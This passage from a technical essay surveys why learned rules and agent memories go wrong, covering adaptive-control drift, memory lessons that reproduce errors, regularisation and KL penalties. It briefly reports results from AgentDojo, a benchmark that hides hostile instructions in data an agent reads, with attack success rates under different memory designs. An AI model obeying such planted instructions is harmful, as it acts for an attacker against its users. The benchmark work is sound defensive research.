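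They showed that the equations for the output and parameter errors contain two operators with infinite gain, so a bounded input can produce an unbounded response. A sinusoidal command at certain frequencies or a very small disturbance can trigger this growth. As the controller's gain rises, the controller begins to excite the fast dynamics missing from its model, and the whole system can become unstable.

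Control engineers argued about the result for years. When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published a journal version under the same title, the editor added a commentary by Karl Åström because of the research the result had prompted. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two main responses. One keeps the adaptive rule and requires persistently exciting commands, while the other changes the rule, for example by adding a penalty that limits the parameters.

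*The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA account, describes the best-known accident involving an adaptive controller. On 15 November 1967, the research aircraft X-15-3 went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, died. The X-15-3 was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system and advanced pilot displays.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reproduces the circumstances behind the aircraft's anomalous behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of its MH-96 controller. Later analysts have criticised this early design because it came with no guarantee of stability or performance. Parameter drift is only one of the problems such a guarantee would address, so the crash is poor evidence for drift in particular. Comparing the aircraft with the other X-15s can't isolate the controller's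 part in the accident either, because the displays also differed.

### Lessons that reproduce themselves

Agent memory can create a similar feedback loop through text. Suppose the refund agent has stored the lesson "if the parcel is late, refund" and follows it on an order from an outside seller. The record of that run shows a complaint, a refund and a satisfied customer. When the agent later extracts lessons from its records, it may well write the same lesson again. Deleting the original lesson would not prevent this, because the record of the run it influenced would still be in the store.

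Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. It differs from ordinary reuse of a bad lesson, in which the agent retrieves the same faulty text, and from the damage that repeated rewriting does to lessons. Wang and colleagues propose Anti-Persistence, a design that stores runs and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent either reads the most relevant past runs or asks a language model to turn them into guidance. The guidance can describe actions that worked, set out a broader plan, or list mistakes to avoid, and the agent deletes it after the task.

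The agent chooses among these four options by looking up as many as ten similar past tasks and comparing how well each option did. An option scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if it needed an extra call to the language model. Recent and closely similar tasks count for more, and a bonus encourages the agent to try options with few results.

Wang and colleagues tested the design with three language models on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld), all in text. They ran ten rounds of 50 training tasks and froze the memory whenever they tested on held-out tasks. They compared Anti-Persistence with three other memory designs, which kept runs, lessons or both, and with four existing agents. ReAct has no memory of earlier tasks, Reflexion and ExpeL keep written reflections or rules, and AutoRefine also prunes lessons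 that seldom help. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved after the last round, both as an average over the nine combinations of model and benchmark and separately for the two combinations in which Anti-Persistence did not come first.

| Method | Average of nine | Gemma, ALFWorld | Gemma, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 40.6 | 72.7 | 44.2 |
| ExpeL | 45.0 | 96.7 | 51.3 |
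| AutoRefine | 46.7 | 88.0 | 43.3 |
| Reflexion | 52.9 | 98.0 | 44.5 |
| Lessons only | 49.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 |
| Runs and lessons | 49.3 | 95.3 | 56.3 |
| Runs only | 53.5 | 96.0 | 51.7 |
| Anti-Persistence | 59.9 | 97.3 | 54.1 |

Both losses were narrow. On ScienceWorld, Anti-Persistence's score had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across three random seeds, so the 2.2-point gap may be noise. Adding stored lessons to stored runs lowered the average by about four points. Of the four memory designs, Anti-Persistence also used the fewest model calls on average, partly because it sometimes read old runs without requesting guidance.

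A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent kept its guidance after use. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout had a success rate of 54.7% when the guidance was deleted and 26.7% when it was kept. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 96.0% with deletion and 92.7% without. Deleting the guidance also did better in both comparisons on WebShop.

These results support deleting lessons, but they do not establish that error reproduction was the cause, since an agent that keeps retrieving the same bad lesson would also do worse. To look for reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged every lesson whose retrieval was associated with a success rate at least five points lower. In most of the six settings, lessons drawn from runs that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 points. Error reproduction would produce this pattern, but so would differences in difficulty between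 kinds of task, since the old and new lessons would both turn up on the harder ones. Wang and colleagues accept that the comparison cannot show cause, and they do not have the number of lessons in each group.

Another test measured the immediate effect of correct and deliberately wrong lessons on 30 AppWorld tasks. The agent solved 23% of the tasks without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with wrong ones. That is five more tasks with correct lessons and about one fewer with wrong ones, so an agent that deletes every lesson also loses useful ones. Screening might let it keep them. When GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before storage, the lessons-only design's score on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding a fixed set of the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

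Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Anti-Persistence does not fully remove the feedback loop. Temporary guidance still affects what the agent does, the agent stores the resulting run, and later guidance may draw on it. Even if the refund agent deleted its lesson after every task, its records would still be full of refunds on outside sellers' orders. The design prevents the direct reuse of stored lessons, but any protection against their indirect influence through past runs depends on which runs the agent retrieves and whether their recorded outcomes are right.

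### When people respond to the rule

A rule can also change its cases by changing how people behave. For example, customers may complain more once they know that the shop pays. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues used the term performative prediction for settings in which using a rule changes the source of its cases. The source is then D(h), which depends on the rule h, rather than a fixed D. Held-out cases collected under an old rule h₀ can be used to estimate the new rule's error on D(h₀), but the shop needs to know its error on D(h).

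Repeated retraining on fresh cases may or may not produce a stable rule. Let c be the share of complaints that the shop checks, and suppose that the share of false complaints is 0.4 × (1 − c). Each month the shop sets c to twice the share of false complaints it has just seen. Starting with no checks, it sees 40% false complaints and checks 80% the next month. It then sees 8% and checks 16%. The swings shrink over time until the shop checks about 44% of complaints and about 22% of all complaints are false.

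If customers respond more strongly, so that the share is 0.6 × (1 − c), the shop sees 60% false complaints and decides to check everything. It then sees none and stops checking, and the cycle repeats. Each new rule suits the month the shop learned it from, and more data from that month would not help.

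## When a stored lesson is applied to a case that only looks alike

Before each task, an agent that keeps written lessons must choose which ones to read. It may choose a lesson that was right for an old case but is wrong for a new one that looks similar. When experience from an old task makes an agent do worse on a new one, researchers call this negative transfer. They detect it by running the same agent on the same tasks without its memory.

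### How an agent finds a lesson

An agent can look up lessons by similarity using an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The agent computes a vector for the new task and picks the stored lessons whose vectors are closest to it in direction.

Some designs add other measures of resemblance. *When Not to Imitate* ranks a lesson s for a situation x by

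score(x, s) = a × similarity of meaning + b × overlap in tools + c × overlap with the lesson's goal and steps

where a, b and c are fixed weights. Each term rises as the old and new cases become more alike. None falls when the new case breaks a condition that the lesson depended on.

A crude measure of similarity, the number of keywords two cases share divided by the number that appear in either, can favour the wrong case. For example, the refund agent's lesson might come from a case with the keywords "parcel, late, money, back, shipped, shop". A complaint about an outside seller, with the keywords "parcel, late, money, back, shipped, seller", scores 5/7, or 0.71. A complaint about the shop's own goods in other words, "order, delayed, refund, please, shipped, shop", scores 2/10, or 0.20. The lesson therefore ranks far higher for the first complaint, where it is wrong, than for the second,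 where it is right. An embedding would narrow the gap, because "refund" and "money back" get similar vectors, but nothing in it makes the deciding word, "shop" or "seller", count for more than the others.

The language model that reads a stored lesson can still detect that it doesn't fit the new case, but only if the lesson states when it applies and the model checks that condition.

### Lessons that are too broad or too narrow

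As before, C(x) = 1 means that a lesson's applicability condition holds in situation x. A lesson is too broad if its action is wrong in some situations where C(x) = 1, and too narrow if its action would have been right in some where C(x) = 0. The lesson "If the parcel is late and the month is December, refund" is both, because it covers outside sellers' parcels in December and leaves out the shop's own late parcels in June.

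A lesson that is too broad produces wrong refunds, which somebody may notice. When a lesson is too narrow, the agent doesn't use it and performs as it would have without it, so a designer who reviews only the runs in which the agent used a lesson will never find this fault.

A lesson can become too broad while the agent is writing it down. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, describe an agent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The instructions required it to click "Back to Search" before starting a new search from a results page. The agent tried to search without going back, got an error, clicked the button and could search again. It stated the rule correctly in its reflection on the run, but the lesson it stored was to click the button whenever it was on a results page, with "always" as the applicability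 condition, so an agent that followed the lesson could never open a product.

### HAMLET's two-way correction

The PRODIGY planner's earlier learning method proved each control rule from a complete theory of the domain. *Lazy Incremental Learning of Control Knowledge for Efficiently Obtaining Quality Plans* (Borrajo and Veloso, 1997) describes HAMLET, a system that learns rules for PRODIGY without such a proof. HAMLET takes a decision that led to a good plan, selects a limited set of features that seem to explain it, and makes those features the rule's condition. The first version of a rule may therefore be too broad or too narrow, and HAMLET corrects it on later problems.

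The planner solves each training problem twice:

1. It ignores all learned rules and searches the whole tree of possible decisions, which reveals every decision that leads to a solution and which solutions are best.
2. It solves the problem again with the current rules, which cut off parts of the tree.
3. HAMLET compares the two trees. Good decisions serve as positive examples, and it uses them to generalise rules that are too narrow. Where a rule led to a wrong decision, HAMLET replaces it with a more specific one.

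For refunds, a first rule might be "if the parcel is late, the shop shipped it and the month is December, refund". After a correct refund in June, the rule would lose the month condition. If it had also lost the condition "the shop shipped it", it would regain that condition after a wrong refund on an outside seller's order.

HAMLET can learn from every decision that leads to a solution, or only from decisions that lead to a best solution and differ from the planner's default choice. Borrajo and Veloso found that the first setting produced many more rules, while the second almost always made planning more efficient and gave better plans. They report gains in block-stacking and transport domains, on problems with up to 50 goals.

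The exhaustive first search takes a lot of computation, but it makes the correction reliable because it shows HAMLET what would have happened after the choices that a rule ruled out. A planner can get this information because it searches inside a model of the world. The refund agent sees only the result of what it did, and it can't handle the same complaint again to find out whether passing it on would have been better.

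### More skills, more confidence in the wrong tool

Many agents built on language models learn their skills only from successful runs. *When Not to Imitate* tests what such skills do when the new case calls for a different tool. Just before a language model names a tool, it has a score, called a logit, for every possible next piece of text. The researchers define the wrong-tool margin as

highest logit among similar but wrong tools − highest logit among the right tool and the option of calling none

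The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a margin of m means the odds are eᵐ to 1 in favour of the wrong tool.

The model would mostly have got these cases wrong anyway. With no skills in its instructions, it had a margin of 7.31, or odds of about 1,500 to 1. Adding two retrieved skills from successful runs raised the margin to 10.71, or about 45,000 to 1. The researchers call this the skill imitation trap.

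Their remedy, Boundary-Aware Skill Memory, adds four fields to a skill's goal, procedure and list of tools: the conditions in which the skill applies, signs of risk, actions to avoid, and ways to recover from an error. The warnings and recovery notes come from failed runs close to the successful one. With these fields, the margin fell to 2.26, about 10 to 1, so on average the model still favoured the wrong tool, though much less strongly.

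Part of the fall was unrelated to what the fields contained. When the researchers instead added irrelevant text of the same length, the margin was 6.60. With extra text about the procedure it was 5.14, so about two-thirds of the drop from 10.71 to 2.26 also occurred with text that gave no conditions or warnings. Both margins are below the 7.31 that the model had without any skills.

A further test also points to the fields as the cause of the trap. The researchers left them in the instructions but prevented the model from using them when it chose. In Qwen3-8B this raised the margin by 3.45, while blocking the procedure or a random stretch of text had no such effect. The researchers report the rise as 69.4% of the trap, although 3.45 is only about 41% of the difference between 10.71 and 2.26. In the larger Qwen3-14B, the same intervention raised the margin by only 0.27.

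The researchers then compared whole agents on AppWorld and on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls the right software functions over several turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Plain skills | Skills with conditions only | All four extra fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BFCL | 34.1 | 33.9 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, BFCL | 39.9 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
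| Qwen3-32B, BFCL | 43.5 | 46.8 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, BFCL | 52.0 | 53.4 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AppWorld | 29.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, AppWorld | 33.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | 62.5 | 66.1 | 60.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, AppWorld | 35.1 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

Plain skills caused negative transfer in two of the eight rows, both on BFCL with the smaller models. They helped in the other six, so negative transfer did occur but was not the usual result on ordinary tasks. The full design scored highest in every row, sometimes by very little. On BFCL it beat plain skills by one task in 800 with the 32-billion-weight model and by three with the largest. On AppWorld its lead with the largest model was three tasks in 168. The paper gives no error bars, and gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The paper's headline gain of 23.8 points on AppWorld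 is measured against the 14-billion-weight agent with no memory, and the gain over plain skills was 10.7 points.

Some BFCL tasks leave out a function the agent needs, so it must avoid calling a similar one instead. These tasks come closest to testing whether an agent misapplies a lesson to a case that only looks alike. The largest model solved 53.0% of them with plain skills and 51.5% with the full design. When the missing item was a parameter, plain skills lowered its score from 44.5% to 40.0%, and the extra fields raised it to 44.0%. In a task-by-task comparison on BFCL, the full design and skills padded with procedure text won about equally often.

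The gains on AppWorld also depended on a repair step, which gives the agent a recovery note after an error. The full 8-billion-parameter agent solved 36.3% of the tasks. Without the repair step, it solved 29.2%, slightly fewer than with no memory. With the repair step but plain skills, it solved 25.6%.

Conditions alone did worse than plain skills in three rows. They also made the small model slightly easier to deceive in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with no memory, 10.0% with plain skills, 10.5% with conditions and 5.9% with all four fields. The researchers suggest that a hostile instruction can appear to satisfy a stated condition. With all four fields, the agent completed 35.9% of its tasks, compared with 41.0% with no memory.

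### Damage from rewriting lessons

A lesson can also lose the condition under which it applies long after the agent stored it. Many designs consolidate their memory by having a language model repeatedly rewrite many stored episodes into a smaller number of general lessons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on grid puzzles with known solutions. In each puzzle, the model had to write a program that selects certain objects in a coloured grid, such as the largest one, and changes them. The puzzles came from six families that differ in which objects to select.

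One experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model received the correct solution to each puzzle in turn and revised its lessons every time. After ten rounds, with those lessons in its instructions, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). When it wrote its lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, its accuracy stayed at or near 100%.

Over ten repetitions, puzzle-by-puzzle revision averaged 55.8% and the single pass averaged 70.0%, with standard deviations of about 7 points. The gap remained, but the single pass no longer looked harmless. Selection probably explains some of the original fall, because the 19 puzzles were ones that the model had happened to solve, and it would have missed some of them on a second attempt even without lessons.

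Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on 33 puzzles it could usually solve. It averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. Selection may explain the small initial drop, since the puzzles were chosen by their scores without memory. It can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because both scores come from runs with memory, which weren't used to choose the puzzles.

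Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each of the 33 puzzles at least once in ten runs. After the first round of consolidation, it never solved 11 of them. Its average was then 55.1%, so it solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons had made it more reliable on some puzzles and stopped it from solving others, as one would expect if they suited only part of the set.

Newer models showed a similar rise and fall. Zhang and colleagues let a general-purpose coding agent freely read, revise and delete its own memory, and tested the agent on 50 puzzles.

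| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best of several scores is partly due to luck, so a fall from the peak is weak evidence of damage. This also applies to the finding that seven published memory systems each declined from their peak in at least one setting. Comparing the last column with the first is safer. Two models ended below their score without memory, one ended level and one ended above it.

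Zhang and colleagues identify three ways in which consolidation spoils lessons:

- The model merges episodes that don't belong together. When it had to consolidate after every eight puzzles, it regularly combined different families into one lesson. When it could choose what to keep, it ended up with a clean set of examples from all six families, but only after 568 puzzles.
- Rewriting removes the conditions. In household tasks, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. On a series of 15 science tasks, a single memory covering every task so far gathered over-general entries at about five times the rate of memories built for one task each.
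- A narrow run of cases produces narrow lessons. After many rounds on one family of puzzles, the model still solved the puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations.

Another experiment limited what the model could do at each update. The table shows accuracy after 400 updates, one puzzle at a time.

| Permitted at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory at all | 38.6% |
| Rewrite entries freely | 43.2% |
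| Only add entries | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solutions themselves | 76.6% |

Forbidding edits to existing entries helped. Hiding them, which prevents an early mistake from influencing later lessons, also helped, but not when the model received eight puzzles at a time. The model scored 70.0% with the best set of lessons and 76.6% with solutions in program code. Zhang and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to information lost when the model first turns a solution into a lesson. But with solutions in ordinary language, the model scored 70.4%, practically the same as with the best set of lessons.

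Outside the puzzles, the case for keeping episodes is strongest in ALFWorld, the set of household tasks. GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of them with no memory and 91.1% with separate summaries of past runs in its instructions. With the best of the three consolidating systems, it completed 75.3%. Results on AppWorld were mixed, and a consolidating system did best with two of the four models. The AppWorld comparison is also somewhat biased towards episodes, because Zhang and colleagues tried six ways of choosing which ones to include.

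### Repairing a failure without learning from it

While consolidation spoils good evidence, an agent that mostly fails has to work out from its own mistakes what it should have done. Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents can do this. For each of ten models, they collected tasks that the model had failed in all three attempts. The agent began with an empty memory, learned only from failed runs, and never saw a score or a correct answer. They tested three designs: ReasoningBank, described earlier; SkillOpt, which edits a written skill; and Evo-Harness, which compiles guidance from past runs.

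After each update, the agent retried the task it had just failed. At intervals, Zhao and colleagues froze its memory and tested it on held-out tasks. Agents repaired some of their failures but seldom improved on new tasks, which the researchers call the repair-generalisation gap. On web tasks in a Reddit-style forum, for example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded on 11.1% of its retries, while its held-out score fell from 55.6% to 48.2%. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6 to 32.2 points out of 100 on WebShop. The gap remained after a run of 800 household tasks.

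Even the repairs may be partly due to chance. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of failing it four times in a row, and its next attempt will still succeed 10% of the time without any lesson. In the web tasks, between 3.5% and 15.4% of retries succeeded.

Annotators compared the lessons from four of these agents with the runs behind them. Depending on the agent and benchmark, between 25% and 53% of updates blamed the wrong cause, and between 20% and 35% dropped a condition or overstated how certain something was. In one telecom task, an agent stored the lesson that it should hand a customer to a colleague after three failed explanations. A later agent asked a customer to find "run_speed_test" in the phone's menus. That was the internal name of a diagnostic tool and not a menu item, so the customer never found it. The agent then applied the lesson and handed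 the customer over, leaving several possible repairs untried. Its own bad instructions had met the lesson's condition. (Zhao and colleagues did not rerun the task without the lesson, so it might have failed anyway.)

Correct lessons can also fail to help on new cases. In five settings, Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had checked and found correct. The agents then repaired slightly more of their old failures, but in four of the five settings their final held-out scores were no better than with no memory. The lessons were too narrow because they were tied to particular steps of the original task, a fault that is not visible when the lessons are used.

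With Qwen3.5-27B, learning only from successful runs raised held-out scores more than learning only from failures, and a mixture of the two usually fell in between. Telling the agent its score, or letting it explore the failed task further, helped less. However, the successful runs came from tasks the model had already solved in all three attempts, while the failures came from tasks it had never solved. The difference in scores may therefore come from the tasks rather than the outcomes, because the easy tasks may resemble more of the held-out set.

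This finding is compatible with the skill imitation trap. A successful run shows a complete procedure that works, which helps in most new cases, but it contains no example of the procedure going wrong. Boundary-Aware Skill Memory uses failures to define a procedure's limits, since they are better suited to that than to writing the procedure itself.

### A control that reverses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of grid games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules of each game by playing. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studies an agent that writes what it learns into scripts and notes. In one game, the action that brings two markers together in level 4 moves them apart in level 5, and the effect reverses again in level 6.

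In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent reused the level 4 direction in level 5 and failed. Checking the direction against the level 4 record could not have prevented this, because it was correct in level 4. In one run, the agent corrected the direction in its script, reused the corrected one in level 6 and failed again. In the other two, it made the direction a parameter that it had to supply before the script would run. In level 6, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions.

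The first repair changed what the agent believed about the direction, while the second recorded that the direction could change. Wu and colleagues found the second kind only in the scripts. In all three runs, the notes gave a new direction as fact for each level and never listed it as something to find out. These were three runs of one game, and their settings differed, so they illustrate the remedy but don't measure how often it works. Agents sometimes do the reverse. In another game, an agent built on a smaller model wrote a script with the step size as a parameter, then replaced the parameter with fixed numbers in the next level.

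### What the remedies cost

Explicit conditions are the most direct remedy, and people can read and correct them. They lengthen the agent's instructions, and Boundary-Aware Skill Memory also checks each proposed tool call against them, sometimes with another language model call. The larger difficulty is knowing which conditions to write, because the refund agent's 200 cases fit many conditions equally well.

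If the agent was right to refund one complaint but should have passed a similar one to an outside seller, comparing the two shows which difference mattered, provided they differ in little else. HAMLET found such contrasting cases by searching every alternative. That is practical only in a simulator or on small problems, so an agent that deals with real customers usually gets its contrasting cases by making the mistake first.

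A parameter takes less work when the agent already suspects that something varies. The refund lesson would become "if the parcel is late, find out who decides on refunds for this order, then act on that", which requires one lookup per complaint. In the grid game the agent could find the direction by trying both, but a refund is hard to take back, so the refund agent needs a way to find out without acting. A parameter also doesn't help with a feature that nobody has thought of. The agents in the grid game added theirs only after they had failed at the first reversal.

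An agent that keeps its episodes can wait for evidence before deciding which details matter. If the old records include who shipped each parcel, the agent can return to them after its first mistake and write the missing condition, even though the detail seemed irrelevant at the time. The agent that Wu and colleagues studied relied on this: it abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a change of level, but it could rebuild what it needed from a complete log. Keeping the episodes requires storage, retrieval and longer instructions. Length alone seems to do little harm to accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues padded the puzzle instructions to about 790,000 tokens (pieces of text), scores fell by less than four points. But the agent has to process all that text for every task, and if nothing is removed, the store eventually exceeds what a model can read.

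An agent can also rely less on lessons that are already damaged. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the instructions given to GPT-5.4 after ten rounds of consolidation, and its score rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The selected instructions were to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the given examples. This works for puzzles, which come with examples to check against, but a customer's message about a late parcel has no such examples.

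## Regularisation as a limit on how far a rule follows its data

Telling GPT-5.4 to treat stored strategies as tentative hints limited how closely it followed lessons that were already damaged. Regularisation applies a similar limit earlier, while the system is learning its rule, so that less of the rule's fit to past cases is due to chance. The limit also makes the system miss some real patterns in those cases, so the designer has to decide how strict it should be.

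### Adding a penalty to the error

Many regularisers change the quantity that the learner minimises. Instead of the error on past cases alone, it minimises

Ê(h) + ν × penalty(h)

where the number ν sets how much the penalty counts. The most common penalty is the sum of the squared weights, known as the L2 penalty or weight decay. With this penalty, each training step shrinks every weight by a small fraction and then corrects it for the latest errors. A weight stays large only if the cases keep pushing it up.

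The heating controller that blamed the heater for the sun's warmth shows both the benefit and the cost. The room follows y = ax + d, with a = 1 and d = 0.05, and the controller's model leaves out d. With the penalty, the controller looks for the estimate â that minimises

(y − âx)² + νâ²

and the minimum is at â = xy / (x² + ν).

| Heater adjustment x | Estimate without penalty | Estimate with ν = 0.01 |
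|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

At x = 1 the data are informative and the penalty has little effect. At x = 0.01, x² is only a hundredth of ν, so the penalty almost determines the estimate. It stops the estimate from drifting to 6, but it would also shrink a correct estimate of 1 almost to zero. A small estimate isn't safe either. To raise the temperature by 3 degrees, a controller with â = 0.06 would call for 3/0.06 = 50 kilowatts, whereas the controller whose estimate had drifted to 6 added half a kilowatt.

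The usual way to choose ν is to train with several values and keep the one with the lowest error on validation cases. Lakhani and Pienaar (2025), in *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives*, describe this procedure and derive the L2 penalty from a prior belief that the weights follow a normal distribution around zero. In their derivation, ν is the variance of the noise in the outcomes divided by the prior variance of the weights, so noisier outcomes justify a heavier penalty.

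This belief is a poor one for the heater, because nobody expects a heater to have no effect. An engineer who thinks a is about 1 could penalise (â − 1)² instead, and the estimate would be 1.05 at both settings. The reference value matters most where the data are weakest, so if the engineer wrongly thought a was 2, the estimate would be 2.04 at x = 0.01 and 1.06 at x = 1.

### Dropout, early stopping and augmentation

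Dropout switches off each unit of a network with probability p at every training step and scales up the remaining ones to compensate. The network then can't depend on one particular combination of units. For a model with a single weight w, the average squared error under dropout is exactly

(y − wx)² + w²x² × p/(1 − p)

so dropout here amounts to weight decay whose strength depends on the size of the input. With p = 0.1 and x = 0.01, the heater estimate would be 5.4. Dropout barely reduces the drift because its penalty shrinks along with the information in the data.

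Early stopping ends training when the error on validation cases stops falling. Its effect is similar to adding a penalty because gradient descent fits the clearest patterns first. Suppose the heater model starts at zero and takes steps of size 0.1. After 50 updates at x = 1, the estimate is 1.04, close to its final value. After 50 updates at x = 0.01, it is only 0.003, still far from its final value of 6. But early stopping needs validation cases from the right source. In the card game with the changed rule, using validation cases from the old rule would have ended training too late.

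Image augmentation alters the training pictures in ways that should not change the right action, such as covering part of the picture. The designer is adding knowledge that the training data lacks, and that knowledge has to be correct. For example, mirroring a driving camera's picture without changing the action from "steer left" to "steer right" would teach the policy to steer the wrong way.

### Regularisers on CoinRun

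These methods were standard in image classification but less common in reinforcement learning, where agents were tested in their training environment, so there was no gap between training and test performance to reduce. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, an early study by members of the group that later built Procgen, tried them on CoinRun. The researchers trained agents on 500 levels and tested them on new levels from the same source. Without the added regularisers, agents solved 99.2% of the training levels and 80.3% of the new ones.

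| Regulariser | Version used | Effect on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Best penalty weight 0.0001 | Noticeably smaller gap |
| Dropout | Best probability 0.1 | Smaller gap, but less so than with weight decay |
| Augmentation | Rectangles of random colour cover parts of the picture | Better scores |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales the output of each convolutional layer using averages over the current batch | Significantly better scores |
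| Randomness | Random actions, or a reward for varied actions | Largest improvement |

Using weight decay, augmentation and batch normalisation together worked only slightly better than using one alone, which suggests that they correct much the same fault. Neither kind of randomness combined well with the other methods, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The ranking is also rough, because agents with dropout or extra randomness trained for 512 million steps and those with weight decay for 256 million.

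More varied training data helped a great deal, even without any of these methods. Agents trained on 4,000 levels solved 95.9% of new ones. The choice of network also mattered, since an older three-layer design trained on 500 levels solved only 70.5% of new levels.

Ghosh and colleagues' later argument for hedging may explain why randomness helped most in these results. Langosco and colleagues later found agents that ran past the coin, which raises a doubt about the scores themselves. In the regulariser study, the coin was at the right-hand end of every test level, so a higher score could mean only that the agent was better at running to the right.

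### The same device in adaptive control

Control engineers developed similar limits to stop parameter drift. One of them, sigma-modification, subtracts a small multiple of the estimate at every update. For the heater, this gives

new â = â + g(y − âx)x − gσâ

The estimate stops moving when (y − âx)x = σâ, which means â = xy / (x² + σ). This is the weight-decay formula with σ in place of ν.

*Scalability Concept for Predictable Closed-Loop Response of Adaptive Controllers* (2014) calls the extra term "damping-like". It also describes e-modification, a variant that multiplies σ by the size of the current error, so the pull towards zero weakens when the controller is tracking well.

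*Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) includes an example in which a disturbance never stops. Without sigma-modification, the controller's four parameter estimates grow without bound, even though the system's output stays very well controlled. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) warns that with sigma-modification, engineers can no longer rely on the estimates to match the true parameters. In the heater example, with g = 1 and σ = 0.01, the estimate falls from its correct value of 1 halfway to 0.06 in about 68 updates, while drift without sigma-modification took about 6,900 updates to get halfway to 6.

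A controller with a dead zone does not update its estimate while its error is below a fixed size, so a correct estimate stays unchanged. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) recommends a dead zone for handling disturbances and sensor noise. *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2023) uses one to stop small or noisy errors from changing the six gains of an autopilot's inner control loop.

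With the heater at x = 0.01 and â = 1, the error is 0.05, so a dead zone of 0.06 blocks the update. But it would block updates for any estimate between 0 and 12, because at this setting all of these estimates predict the temperature to within 0.06 degrees. If the engineer underestimates the sunshine and sets the dead zone at 0.03, the estimate drifts to â = 3, where the error has fallen to 0.03.

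Projection lets the estimate move freely inside fixed bounds and stops it at the edge. With bounds of 0.5 and 2, the heater's estimate would stop drifting at 2, and a cold draught could not make it negative. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in experiments but that there is no well-defined procedure for choosing the bound. One suggestion is to base it on how far the controller's parameters move in several runs without projection, but the bound then depends on the conditions in those runs.

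### Staying close to a reference policy

A language model has far too many weights for an engineer to suggest a sensible value for each. Developers can instead penalise changes in its behaviour, measured from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it was before the current stage of training. The training objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For one situation, it is the sum over actions a of

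π(a) × ln(π(a) / π_ref(a))

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the new policy often takes actions that were rare under the reference.

If the policy can assign any probabilities to actions, the best ones are proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β), where r(a) is the reward for action a. Suppose the refund agent gets a reward of 1 for passing a complaint to an outside seller and 0 for refunding it. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of passing it on by e², or about 7.4. If the reference policy passed on half of such complaints, the new one passes on 88%. If the reference policy passed on 1%, the new one passes on only 7%, so a strong penalty preserves the reference policy's bad behaviour as well as its good behaviour. With β = 0.1, the new policy passes on more than 99% even when the reference policy passed on 1%.

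Lakhani and Pienaar also describe trust-region methods, which limit the divergence between one version of the policy and the next. Many small updates can still take the policy far from where it began.

Distance from the original policy may also predict forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before training. Forgetting produces broken cases, which the old rule solved and the new one does not. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on language models and robot models. At similar performance on the new task, RL preserved earlier abilities much better than SFT. They found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, determined how much a model forgot.

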